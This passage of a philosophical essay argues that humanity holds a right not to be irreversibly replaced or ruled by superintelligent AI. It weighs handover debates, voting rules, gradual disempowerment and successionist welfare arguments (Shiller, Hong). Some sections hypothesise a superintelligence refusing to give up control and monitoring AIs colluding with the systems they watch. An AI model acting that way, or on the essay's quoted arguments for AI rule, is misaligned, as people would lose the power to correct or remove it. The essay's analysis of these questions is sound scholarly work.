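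Many people who expect a handover do not share Alexander's enthusiasm. Someone who builds AI at a large company told Teslo that it was not the outcome he preferred, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this attitude the "silent consensus". He thinks people share it because they believe handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In a lecture at Harvard, he urged his audience to reject it. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay based on the lecture, considers how people can keep control of their institutions.

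The belief that handover is inevitable has some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the alternatives people suggest are either worse than handover or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. He quotes an OpenAI employee, writing under the name roon, who thinks organisations that commit themselves to AI have done better than others, so organisations with very different goals end up giving more and more of themselves to it. Through this competition, people could lose control of the future without anyone deciding to give it up.

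The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people can stay in charge by using AI to monitor and control other AI. Mowshowitz points out that this plan requires a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz's claim covers only the plans he has seen, so a better plan could refute it. Even if he is right, he has shown only that people must choose between handover and doing without superintelligence. A developer who chooses handover cannot excuse it as inevitable while people can still do without superintelligence.

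#### Amodei's denial

On 25 November 2026 Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's head, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI and had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he had said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

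Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports him saying that even if a centralised authority could make more efficient decisions, this would not justify giving up self-determination. This is very close to the third premise of the argument. He also distinguished governing from completing tasks. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software by itself.

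Not everyone accepted Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public. The closest thing to contrary evidence Mowshowitz found was a 2023 company slide, which he doubts had full approval.

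Most of the remarks that Mills collected are about tasks. Amodei's remark about an economy in which AI distributes resources is different, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he presented that economy as only one possibility. On this evidence, his denial seems credible as a statement of his own view, though it does not cover what his colleagues think. If roon is right about competition, one executive's wishes may make little difference.

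The distinction between governing and completing tasks may also be hard to maintain. Suppose AI writes the software, designs the drugs and prepares the advice on which ministers act. People would still hold every public office, but they might no longer be able to tell whether the advice was any good. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. If that happened, members of parliament could still vote, but they would have little understanding of what they were voting for.

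### Whether humanity has any control to lose

A sceptic can return to the objection that humanity cannot lose control it has never had.

The sceptic overstates the case, since people have occasionally made a decision for the whole world and carried it out. A worldwide vaccination campaign had ended smallpox by 1980, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These are small exceptions, and the sceptic is right that nobody decided most of what has shaped history.

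But lacking control now is different from never being able to gain it, just as a child who does not yet run its own life is different from one who is prevented from ever doing so. A sceptic may reply that the chance of gaining control is worth little if humanity would never have taken it, and that a few hundred thousand years of failure suggest it would not have. But for nearly all of that time, most people did not know that the others existed. Worldwide decisions became practical only with fast communications, so the relevant record of failure is less than two centuries long.

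People can also object to being dominated even when they have lost no control. Passengers on a drifting ship have no control over where it goes, but nobody rules them. If a stranger takes the wheel and they can never remove him, he becomes their master, even though they had no control to lose. They may be much safer with him at the wheel, and if the ship is heading for rocks, they should be grateful to him. The danger would justify his steering past the rocks, but it would not entitle him to stay in control afterward.

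### What the right would contain

The right could protect humanity's continued existence, its final say over the future, or its power to take back control. A right to continued existence would not help in the caretaker case. The grounds for self-determination also support such a right only indirectly, in that a group must exist to govern itself.

A right to the final say would let humans always overrule an AI on any important question. This would certainly prevent domination by AI. However, humanity has no institution that could exercise a final say, so somebody would have to build one, and many people would fear a world government as much as an AI. People would also often overrule the AI wrongly, and people would die as a result of some of those mistakes.

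A standing power to take control back fits the arguments better. Pettit gives an example of how such a power can make dependence acceptable. Someone who wants to drink less gives you the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells you to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. If you refuse him a drink tonight, you interfere with his choice but do not dominate him, because he set the terms and can end the arrangement tomorrow. Humanity could let AI run the power grid, watch for new diseases and even settle some political questions on similar terms. Those who build AI would then have a duty not to create a ruler that people could never remove, and they can respect it now, before humanity has any institutions of its own.

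This version also makes the third premise easier to defend. On the interest theory, a less burdensome duty needs a less important interest to justify it. People with a standing power to take back control could enjoy most of the benefits of an AI's competence for as long as they were satisfied with it. They would lose those benefits only if they used that power, or if the AI could not do its work properly under an arrangement that people could end.

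People must actually be able to dismiss the AI, though, and a contractual right to do so would not be enough. They would need to understand enough of what the AI was doing to know when to dismiss it, and they would need to be able to live without it. If no one remembered how to run a hospital or a power station, people could not dismiss the AI without endangering their own lives.

A superintelligence might also be able to refuse to give up control. If it would give up control only because it was willing to, people would depend on its goodwill, like a slave whose master has promised to free him whenever he asks. Barak's proposal might help if the monitoring AI systems answered to people and could not join forces with the systems they monitored. If no such safeguard is possible, the only way to respect the right is Mowshowitz's remaining option, not building superintelligence. The duty would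 then be demanding, because people would have to give up every cure and discovery that only a superintelligence could provide.

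## Who decides for humanity, and who is bound

People might decide that those cures matter more to them than the right does. People can usually waive their rights, as a patient does when she lets a surgeon operate, and the fourth premise applies only if humanity has not validly consented to replacement. But no company or single government has the authority to consent for everyone. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building superintelligence, Aguirre (2025) accepts that people may one day choose to create AI systems that are more like benefactors than tools. He wants "humanity as a whole" to make that decision deliberately. The obvious way to do that is to vote.

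### A vote of eight billion people

Suppose the world holds a referendum on an irreversible handover, and of eight billion people, 7.2 billion (90 per cent) vote yes and 800 million vote no. This count includes more than two billion children, so it assumes that they vote or that adults vote for them. Whether the handover passes depends on the voting rule.

| Rule | Does the handover pass? | Main difficulty |
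|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Yes, with about 3.2 billion votes to spare | The losers can never win a later vote |
| Three-quarters majority | Yes, with 1.2 billion votes to spare | The losers can never win a later vote |
| 95 per cent majority | No, by 400 million votes | It is hard to say why 95 per cent is enough and 90 per cent is not |
| Unanimity | No | One person can refuse on everyone's behalf |
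| Approval by every people | It depends on where the opponents live | Scattered opponents get no protection |

Majority rule is fair partly because people who lose one election can try to persuade others and win the next. After an irreversible handover, the AI would still be in charge even if the 800 million persuaded everyone else on Earth that the vote had been a mistake. Requiring a larger majority makes a mistake less likely, but it doesn't let people reverse one. Americans banned alcohol through a constitutional amendment, which needed very broad support, and repealed it with another fourteen years later.

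If two sisters own a boat together, neither may sell it alone. By the same reasoning, if eight billion people jointly hold a right not to be replaced, perhaps each of them can veto a handover to AI successors. But then one hermit could block a handover that would bring everyone else a cure for cancer. A defender of the veto can reply that people who refuse a handover can still accept one later, whereas people who accept one can't undo it. This is a good reason to make acceptance harder than refusal, but it doesn't justify giving one person a veto, because refusal is also permanent for people who die waiting for the hermit to change his mind.

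If every people had to approve, the same worldwide result could pass or fail depending on where the 800 million opponents live. If they were spread evenly, every country would vote yes by nine to one. If they were concentrated, they could include the entire population of Europe, or form bare majorities in countries with almost 1.6 billion inhabitants, a fifth of humanity. The rule would protect Icelanders who vote no together, but not opponents who are a small minority everywhere. Giving each people the outcome it voted for would not work either, because Iceland cannot keep human control over what new kinds of mind come into being if the AI decides this for the rest of the world.

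These difficulties shrink if people can end the arrangement. A majority could then put an AI in charge for ten years, and the losers could campaign to dismiss it. The rule for dismissing the AI would matter as much as the rule for appointing it. If dismissal required 90 per cent of the vote, slightly more than 800 million supporters could keep everyone else under the AI's rule indefinitely.

### Whether an irreversible surrender can be valid

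In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should normally be free to do as they like with their own lives, but that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery. Mill reasoned that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his freedom, and that this reason does not support letting him sell himself, because he would give up all his later choices. He concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free".

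Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery does not depend on how the master behaves, so it applies to a kind caretaker as well as a cruel one. If we respect a referendum because people should govern themselves, that reason cannot support a vote to permanently give up self-government.

However, people accept some irreversible choices as valid, such as giving a kidney to a brother. Mill could answer that the donor gives up one option and keeps the others, whereas a slave keeps none. A caretaker that let people choose their jobs, spouses and local governments would take much less from each person than slavery does. But it would take nearly everything that humanity could decide as a group, so Mill's argument is stronger against a surrender by humanity than against one by any individual.

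Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill and thought that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. Even if he was right, people who sold themselves would not also be selling their children. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a father cannot bind his children by any agreement he makes. An irreversible handover would bind the voters' children and everyone born after them, so it would be invalid even on Nozick's view. At most, living people could give up their own share of control for their own lifetimes, and the AI would have to offer control back to each new generation.

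This makes the right partly an immunity. The living may delegate humanity's authority, but they have no power to give it away permanently.

### People who are not yet born

The living also bind their descendants if they refuse to hand power to an AI. Children born into a world that humans run have not consented to its wars or its diseases. So unborn people's inability to consent doesn't by itself rule out either choice. But a later generation that disliked human rule could still hand power to an AI, whereas it could not undo a handover it disliked.

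The harder puzzle is the one Johnson raised about births. People who owe their existence to the handover can hardly say that it made them worse off. Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem. Woods reviews several attempts to solve it. They start from interests, because most writers accept that the will theory of rights cannot solve it, since future people have no will to exercise yet.

Derek Bell proposes that an act can violate a person's rights by leaving her below a minimum standard, even if she would not otherwise have existed. On this account, we compare her life with that standard rather than with another life she might have had. Woods doubts that this avoids the problem, because we still identify the wrongful act by comparing it with another course of action. But we can make that comparison without claiming that any one person would have fared better under the other course.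 We need only say that one course leads to people who live below the standard and the other does not.

The philosopher Jonas Brännmark raises two further objections, both weaker here than in the environmental cases Woods has in mind. The first is that standards vary with time and place. Few people today, for example, would accept nineteenth-century standards of health. Standards of self-government vary too, but permanent rule by an AI that no one can remove seems to fall below any reasonable one. That would change if people stopped thinking of self-government as part of a decent life, which might happen if an AI caretaker ruled for long enough. The second objection is that what happens to people in the distant future depends heavily on the governments in between, so we cannot be responsible for all of it. But after an irreversible handover, no later human government could change the outcome,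 so the responsibility would stay with those who made the decision.

Axel Gosseries argues that parents must not make it impossible for their children to meet the children's own obligations to the grandchildren, a view that doesn't rely on the rights of people who don't exist yet. If each generation owes the next a share in governing the world, a handover wrongs the children already alive, because it leaves them with nothing to pass on. Each duty holds only between overlapping generations, so nobody needs to have a duty to someone born centuries later. Under this argument, the last generation in the childless case has no duty to have children, because it owes nobody a share.

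### What people say they want

Public consent is already a political demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, gathered more than 70,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that this will be safe and controllable. The statement does not specify which public it means or how much support would be enough. Its wording suggests that the public could agree to the development of superintelligence, but that would not by itself be agreement to let it rule.

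The institute also published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults from the same autumn. It described superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sixty-four per cent thought that developers should never build such AI (30 per cent) or should first confirm that they could control it and make it safe. Only 16 per cent wanted development to proceed through normal business or as fast as possible. On the item closest to handover, 65 per cent considered the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to build such AI. But 67 per cent considered solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to build it, so many respondents must have considered both reasons good.

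Newer surveys point the same way. In September 2026, the same firm asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Fifty-eight per cent opposed companies building it, and 61 per cent believed humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that month, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

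In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to an outright ban on more powerful AI systems by 66 per cent to 21, and to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8. Voters may not hold these opinions very strongly. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

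All these respondents were Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of humanity. The poll in which half of Europeans favoured replacing some members of parliament with AI suggests that opinion elsewhere may differ. The surveys also asked about AI that companies might build, not about permanently giving up a right. No survey could amount to consent, but a developer who claimed to have humanity's agreement would need some evidence of it, and these results are evidence against the claim.

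### Developers, states and AI systems

In 2016 Sam Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained that if he weren't involved, he would ask why OpenAI got to decide what happened to him. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres points out that no such board exists, calls the promise a lie, and describes building superintelligence without people's permission as tyranny. But an unfulfilled plan is not necessarily a lie, and companies routinely launch products without asking the public, which isn't usually considered tyranny. Altman's question was still a good one, and it becomes more pressing if the product could end everyone else's ability to decide.

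It is odd for an AI developer to owe humanity a duty, because the people who run the company are part of humanity and would seem to hold part of the right against themselves. The same is true of the officials who run a state.

We can avoid this puzzle because a member of a group can wrong the others, or the group itself, by disposing of something that is only partly his. If one of the two sisters sells the boat without asking, she wrongs her sister and not herself. Similarly, engineers who created an AI that nobody could remove would wrong everyone who had not authorised them. The puzzle is even smaller on the corporate conception, since a treasurer can wrong his association although he is one of its members.

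The sister would also wrong her co-owner if she lent the boat to someone she knew would never return it. The same reasoning answers a developer who objects that it sells nothing of humanity's and only builds a machine. The duty still leaves developers a great deal of freedom. Just as the sister may take the boat out on Saturdays without asking, they may build AI that diagnoses diseases or writes software, as long as people can still do without it.

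States have a duty not to carry out a handover to AI successors. Approval by their own citizens does not release them from this duty, because those citizens can't consent for foreigners. States also have a duty to stop companies in their territory from carrying out a handover. This second duty may matter more in practice, since a company under pressure from its rivals is unlikely to stop on its own.

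AI systems are the only possible duty-bearers outside humanity. On List's account of moral agency, a system could have duties if it could judge whether its choices were right or wrong and act on that judgement. Such an AI would have a duty not to take power even though it had never agreed to one, just as people have a duty not to kill without having agreed to it. If an AI without those abilities took over, only the people who had built or released it could have wronged anyone. Either way, it makes sense to direct the duty mainly at developers and states, because people can hold them to it before such an AI exists.

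### When nobody decides

Humanity could gradually lose control without a referendum, a coup or an AI that wanted power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people's work. About 60 per cent of America's national output goes to workers, and every government relies on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on human workers would lose out to their competitors. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich states answer less to their people because they depend little on taxing them.

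Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant. Some remedies would create new problems. For example, if the state paid everyone an income out of AI profits, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may be richer than ever but have less and less influence. Relative disempowerment resembles the caretaker case, except that no one appointed a caretaker.

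Not every such loss is a wrong. European aristocrats lost most of their power as industry grew, and few people think they were entitled to keep it. But they lost power over other people, whereas humanity would lose power over its own affairs.

A sceptic can still say that drift is like an asteroid, which destroys a great deal but wrongs nobody. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that so few people would shape the process. He complains that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies or redirected them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that companies growing rich from AI would use their money to influence governments and public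 opinion. That might weaken the opposition, but identifiable people would be doing the influencing.

Billions of individual choices to use AI could add up to a world without human government, even though nobody agreed to that result. A sceptic may conclude that people consented because they chose at every step, but a woman who asks a chatbot for tax advice has agreed only to the advice.

Drift also weakens the argument from domination. Chin and colleagues stress that humans can lose control without AI gaining it, for example if a group can no longer come together to choose its goals. There might then be no master to complain about, only many competing systems that nobody directs. People would have lost the ability to set goals together, and they would need to show that somebody owed it to them to preserve that ability.

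Suppose a hundred farms each take a little water from a river, and the river dries up before it reaches a village. At first, no farmer may have done anything wrong. But once the farmers know what is happening, they owe it to the villagers to try to agree on limits, and a government that could impose limits but refuses also wrongs the villagers. Gradual disempowerment could violate humanity's right in the same way. The wrong would begin when people who understood the process and could help stop it refused to, or when a company fought regulation to keep profiting from the process.

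This answer assumes that someone could stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. Although governments cannot have a duty to do the impossible, they can still have a duty to look for a plan. A government that never looked could hardly use the lack of a plan as an excuse.

### Whether the right would oppress people

Rights that belong to large groups make many people uneasy, because a government may claim to enforce them against the group's own members. In 1966 Romania's communist rulers banned most abortions to raise the birth rate, and by common estimates about ten thousand women died from illegal ones. A government that believed humanity had a right to continue might do something similar if people stopped having children. It might also forbid people to merge with machines, on the grounds that doing so would be abandoning the species.

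One response is that humanity's right binds only outsiders. A couple who decide against children would then have no duty under it, and neither would a man who replaced his failing body with machinery. But AI developers and presidents are not outsiders either, so the right would not bind them. It would bind only AI systems, and it would begin to protect people only once an AI could take over, when people might no longer be able to enforce it.

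The rule about the boat is better because it depends on whether someone is disposing of what belongs to everyone, regardless of whether that person is a member. A couple can decide for themselves whether to have children, and a woman can decide for herself to connect her brain to a computer. If people who had merged with machines went on to rule everyone else, they would violate the right by ruling, but they would have done nothing wrong by merging. The drawback is that the right does not forbid the childless case. Unless somebody manipulates people out of having children, nobody in that case exceeds their own authority, however many make the same choice.

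Enforcing the duty on developers could also threaten people's freedom, for instance if governments monitored everyone's computers. Aguirre proposes capping the computing power anyone may use for AI and enforcing the cap through the few companies that make specialised chips. This would be much less intrusive than monitoring the public, though it would work less well if people learned to build dangerous AI on ordinary computers.

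The right would still block the permanent handover that 7.2 billion people voted for. But those people could have much of what they wanted. Each could follow an AI's advice in everything, and a town could let an AI run its affairs for as long as its residents kept voting to renew the arrangement. They could not impose a permanent ruler on neighbours who objected, or on their own grandchildren.

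## Whether valuable successors could override the right

Those who object to a permanent AI ruler might have to accept one if AI successors were valuable enough. The fifth premise of the argument is that they would not have to. This premise could be false for two reasons. Successors might make the world so much better that keeping humans in charge would mean giving up too much value, or they might have rights of their own that conflict with humanity's.

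### The case for making way

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) contains the most direct argument from value. Shiller assumes that people will learn to build minds with every morally important feature of human ones, including consciousness, love and creativity, but without cruelty, ageing or insatiable desires. Such beings would have better lives than humans and use fewer resources. He concludes that people should then let humanity die out and devote its resources to them.

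Shiller's main premise is that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. He supports this with climate change. Most people think it wrong to enrich ourselves by warming the planet if later generations will suffer far more than we gain. The wrong seems to be that we chose a future with less well-being over one with more. It cannot be that we made any of those people worse off, because they would not have existed if we had chosen differently (the non-identity problem). Shiller argues that we would be open to the same criticism if we chose a mediocre human future over a splendid artificial one.

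He also answers several objections. If a good life needs obstacles, he argues, designers can include the right number of them, and it would be surprising if humans already had exactly that number. Improving humans instead of replacing them would probably be harder than designing new minds, and the improved humans would still need farmland. If humans add to the world's diversity, a "token number" of them could go on living in small communities.

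Shiller, however, does not propose to override anyone's rights. He excludes force and suicide, accepts that people may have a right to decide whether to have children, and describes replacement as "the good and decent thing" for the species to do. He is therefore proposing that people choose, for a moral reason, not to have children, which humanity's right does not forbid. To justify overriding the right, someone would also have to argue that replacement would do enough good to justify forcing people to make way.

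Shiller's premise also applies only when living people would lose little. He thinks this could be the case, because the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. If Scheffler is right about how much people's projects depend on a human future, that company would not make up for what they lost.

Successors might also be valuable because they make better decisions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that it is very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Such systems might notice injustices that people would overlook for centuries. That is an excellent reason to ask for their advice and usually to take it. But better moral judgement does not give a woman authority over her neighbour, and it is unclear why it would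 give an AI authority over people.

### Replacing one human with ten AIs

Hong (2024) opposes replacement in *Group prioritarianism* but shows that most theories of welfare favour it. He imagines AI systems, which he calls supers, that are far better than people at turning resources into well-being. The resources that support one happy human would support ten supers, each with a hundred times the human's well-being. Suppose a future world could support a hundred humans, and we replace them one at a time with ten supers each. If every replacement makes the world better, the best world contains a thousand supers and no humans.

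The table works this out, giving each human a well-being of 1 and each super a well-being of 100.

| What makes a population better | 100 humans | 50 humans and 500 supers | 1,000 supers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher total well-being | 100 | 50,050 | 100,000 |
| Higher average well-being | 1 | 91 | 100 |
| Higher total, with extra weight for the worse off (the square root of each individual's well-being) | 100 | 5,050 | 10,000 |
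| Higher total, ignoring any well-being above the best human level (here 1) | 100 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Higher total, counting only well-being above a minimum of 0.5 per life | 50 | 49,775 | 99,500 |

The third row represents prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. This view still favours replacing humans with supers, even though humans are much worse off. Taking square roots reduces a super's value from 100 to 10, but ten supers are still worth a hundred times as much as the human they replace. Even the fourth theory, which gives no credit for superhuman happiness, favours the swap because ten good lives are better than one.

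Person-affecting views hold that one population is better than another only if somebody is better off in it. They reject the swap, because the supers are different individuals from the humans who would otherwise have lived. But these views don't favour the humans either, and Hong shows that they cannot rank the two populations as equally good. Suppose the two populations were equally good, and we then made one of the supers much happier. The population of supers would then be better than the human one, although nobody from the human population would be better off in it, which contradicts the view. Its supporters must say that the two populations cannot be compared. A weaker version, on which benefits to particular people are one consideration among several, still favours the supers because their total wellbeing is so large.

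### A share for the worse-off group

Hong's solution is to extend prioritarianism from individuals to groups. His theory, group prioritarianism, gives well-being more weight when it goes to members of a group that has less of it.

Hong supports this with cases where people already seem to care about groups. Suppose two equally qualified and equally well-off people apply for a job, and one belongs to a historically marginalised group. Many people think it would do more good to hire that person. Or suppose a nature reserve would give a hundred polar bears 5 units of well-being each per year, while a shopping mall on the same site would give a thousand humans 1 unit each. The mall would produce twice as much well-being but wipe out the bears, and many people would prefer the reserve. The last case is reparations, which can seem right even after an oppressed group has caught up with its former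 oppressors.

For humans and supers, the theory gives this formula:

O(X) = g(wₛ(xₛ)) + g(wₕ(xₕ))

Here xₛ and xₕ are the percentages of all resources that go to supers and humans. The functions wₛ and wₕ convert those resources into each group's total well-being, and g converts a group's well-being into its contribution to O(X), the overall value of the population. Because g rises more and more slowly, each extra unit of well-being counts for less if the group already has a lot.

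Supers turn resources into well-being a thousand times as efficiently as humans, since the resources that support one human can support ten supers, each with a hundred times the well-being. If g is the square root, the best split maximises √(1000xₛ) + √xₕ, where the percentage shares xₛ and xₕ add up to 100. Supers then get a thousand times as much as humans, which leaves humanity about 0.1 per cent. If supers were ten thousand times as efficient, humanity would get about 0.01 per cent. If g is a logarithm, which flattens out faster, each group gets half, however efficient the supers are.

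A tenth of one per cent of everything a spacefaring civilisation could reach might be far more than people have ever used, but the square-root version protects this share very weakly. Overall value is about 316.4 with the best split and about 316.2 with no humans at all. Losing humanity would therefore reduce the world's value by about one part in two thousand, and making the supers 0.1 per cent more efficient would fully compensate for it. The logarithmic version protects each group too strongly. It gives a group with no well-being a value of minus infinity, so nothing could compensate for the loss of humanity or the polar bears.

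The result also depends on which groups count. If each individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and supers form one group, it becomes a standard theory about totals. Either way, it favours the supers. Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those that help explain large differences in well-being, as the distinction between humans and supers does. To exclude contrived groups, such as people who are exactly as well off as a man called Bob, he relies on our judgements about which redistributions would be improvements. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it will not persuade a successionist, because the dispute is about whether redistribution from supers to humans would be an improvement.

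The theory also has the odd result that, if one candidate for a chocolate bar is Egyptian, who should get it might depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Hong accepts this because he thinks past injustice to a group should matter. He is more worried by a case in which a few royals are splendidly happy and a vast population has lives barely worth living. If that population is large enough, its total well-being exceeds the royals', and it can then be better to add one mediocre prince than to double the well-being of everyone else. He suggests either giving less weight to numbers when measuring a group's well-being or accepting the result.

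Hong also has to avoid implying that people could improve the world by inventing groups. Because g flattens out, two groups with 500 units each count for more than one group with 1,000. Oppressing bald people just enough to make them a separate group would then seem to improve the world. He therefore holds that worlds containing different groups cannot be compared. This means that creating supers would not make the world better, so we have no reason to do it. But if supers came to exist, letting them replace humanity would be worse than sharing with them, since the human group already exists in both of those futures.

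Even if all this is correct, Hong gives humanity a share of resources because doing so makes the world better, not because anyone owes it to humanity. The size of the share depends on how quickly g flattens out, and in the square-root version it shrinks whenever the supers become more efficient. The formula also doesn't require humans to control their share. A caretaker that used it to keep them happy would fully satisfy the formula.

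### When successors outnumber people

AI systems with competing interests might come to outnumber people, which could also weaken humanity's right itself. On Raz's account, a joint right becomes stronger as more people share the interest behind it.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, suggests that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude. He counts AI systems that show enough of certain observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, but leaves open whether they feel anything. His figures therefore estimate how many candidates for moral concern there will be.

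Suppose eight billion humans each have an interest of weight 1 in directing their own future, and eighty billion digital minds each have an interest of weight 0.2 in taking control of it. Humanity's interests add up to 8 billion and the digital minds' to 16 billion. The digital minds' interests would override the right, even though each human had five times as much at stake as each digital mind. If humanity's total were larger, a company that wanted control could raise the other total by running more copies of the digital minds.

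It is also unclear how to count digital minds. One model on one group of computers might be a virtual friend to a hundred people. Shiller would count a hundred minds, because he counts users' relationships, but someone who counted models would find only one. Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, notes that parallel instances of the same program make it hard to say what counts as a distinct digital mind. It would be strange if the strength of humanity's right could change a hundredfold depending on how we count.

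The corporate conception avoids this weakness. Iceland has fewer people than Brazil, but its right to govern itself does not seem weaker. Likewise, if humanity were a single right-holder, the strength of its right would not depend on numbers. A supporter of the collective conception could partly adopt this answer by saying that a joint right requires many people but does not keep getting stronger as more join, though this would depart from Raz.

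A better reply is that digital minds can satisfy any interest they have in directing their own lives without directing ours, so their numbers do not count against humanity's right to self-government. India has well over a thousand times as many people as Bhutan, but Indians have an interest in governing India, not an interest in ruling Bhutan that could count against its independence. Numbers do matter when both groups need the same things. Eighty billion minds might have a strong claim to a larger share of the world's electricity, and humans might have to use less of it, but that claim would not entitle the digital minds to govern humans.

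### What it would take to override the right

The right could still give way in an emergency. Most people who believe in rights treat them as constraints, which nobody may violate just to produce a better result. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Many philosophers add a threshold of stakes above which the constraint no longer holds. Perhaps the surgeon may kill one person to stop a plague that would kill a million.

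Successionists can argue that if supers could produce a thousand times as much well-being as humans, and there could be trillions of them, the gain would pass any threshold for overriding the right. But the examples that make thresholds plausible are about preventing disasters. Hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may kill a patient so that a million extremely happy people will be born. If the benefit of creating happy new beings does not count towards the threshold for one patient, it is hard to see why it should count towards the threshold for humanity.

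*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) applies a similar standard to protecting AI systems. It holds that if AI persons had a fundamental right to liberty and continued existence, governments could not take it away without a compelling competing right, such as humans' right to safety. Under the same rule, someone else's right might override humanity's right to direct its future, but a larger amount of good alone would not.

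Minds that do not exist yet have no competing right, because if nobody ever builds them, no one misses out. Beard and Kaczmarek would disagree, since they think people who are never born can have a claim to exist. But their view implies that a vast number of possible people have a complaint against every couple who could raise another child and don't. Shiller's climate argument does not require such claims. It shows at most that we have a reason to prefer the better future, and that reason can be strong even if we don't owe that future to anyone.

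This does not undermine the rights of future humans, which, as Feinberg argued, depend on their coming to exist. People born under an AI caretaker in 2300 could object to that arrangement, but if no one creates AI successors, none will exist to object.

Once successors exist, however, they count like anyone else with the same interests. A developer could exploit this by creating billions of minds that can survive only by using what humanity has, and then arguing that humanity must meet their needs. Suppose a woman invites fifty people to stay in the flat she shares with a friend, and a blizzard traps them there. The guests have done nothing wrong, and it would be wrong for the friend to send them out to freeze. The friend may have to give up her sofa and most of her food. But the flat does not become the guests', and the woman who invited them owes her friend an apology and probably some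 money. If the minds would die without more electricity, humanity might have to supply it for the time being, and the developer would have wronged everyone who had to go without.

### Whether the right is a prejudice

Successionists may reply that the discussion is biased because it gives humans a right they would hold only as members of a species. *Science and Speciesism* explains that critics of speciesism believe comparable interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species.

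Bernard Williams responds to this charge in *The Human Prejudice*. He distinguishes what matters to the universe from what matters to us, and thinks the universe has no point of view from which humans could be more or less important than other beings. Opponents of speciesism often say that we should care about properties such as self-awareness instead, but Williams asks why those properties should matter and being human should not. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters for the same reason. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, Williams thinks his opponents are again assuming that some things are more important than others from the universe's point of view.

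Williams ends with a story that closely resembles the caretaker case. Benevolent aliens arrive with far more experience than we have of running peaceful societies. They have found that cultural independence causes instability, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Some people would collaborate and others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to an ethical idea that we already have, loyalty to one's species, which resembles loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group. If the aliens decided that the universe would be better without us, the collaborators could not be sure that their wish to survive was more than a prejudice, because they had already dismissed loyalty to humanity as one. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

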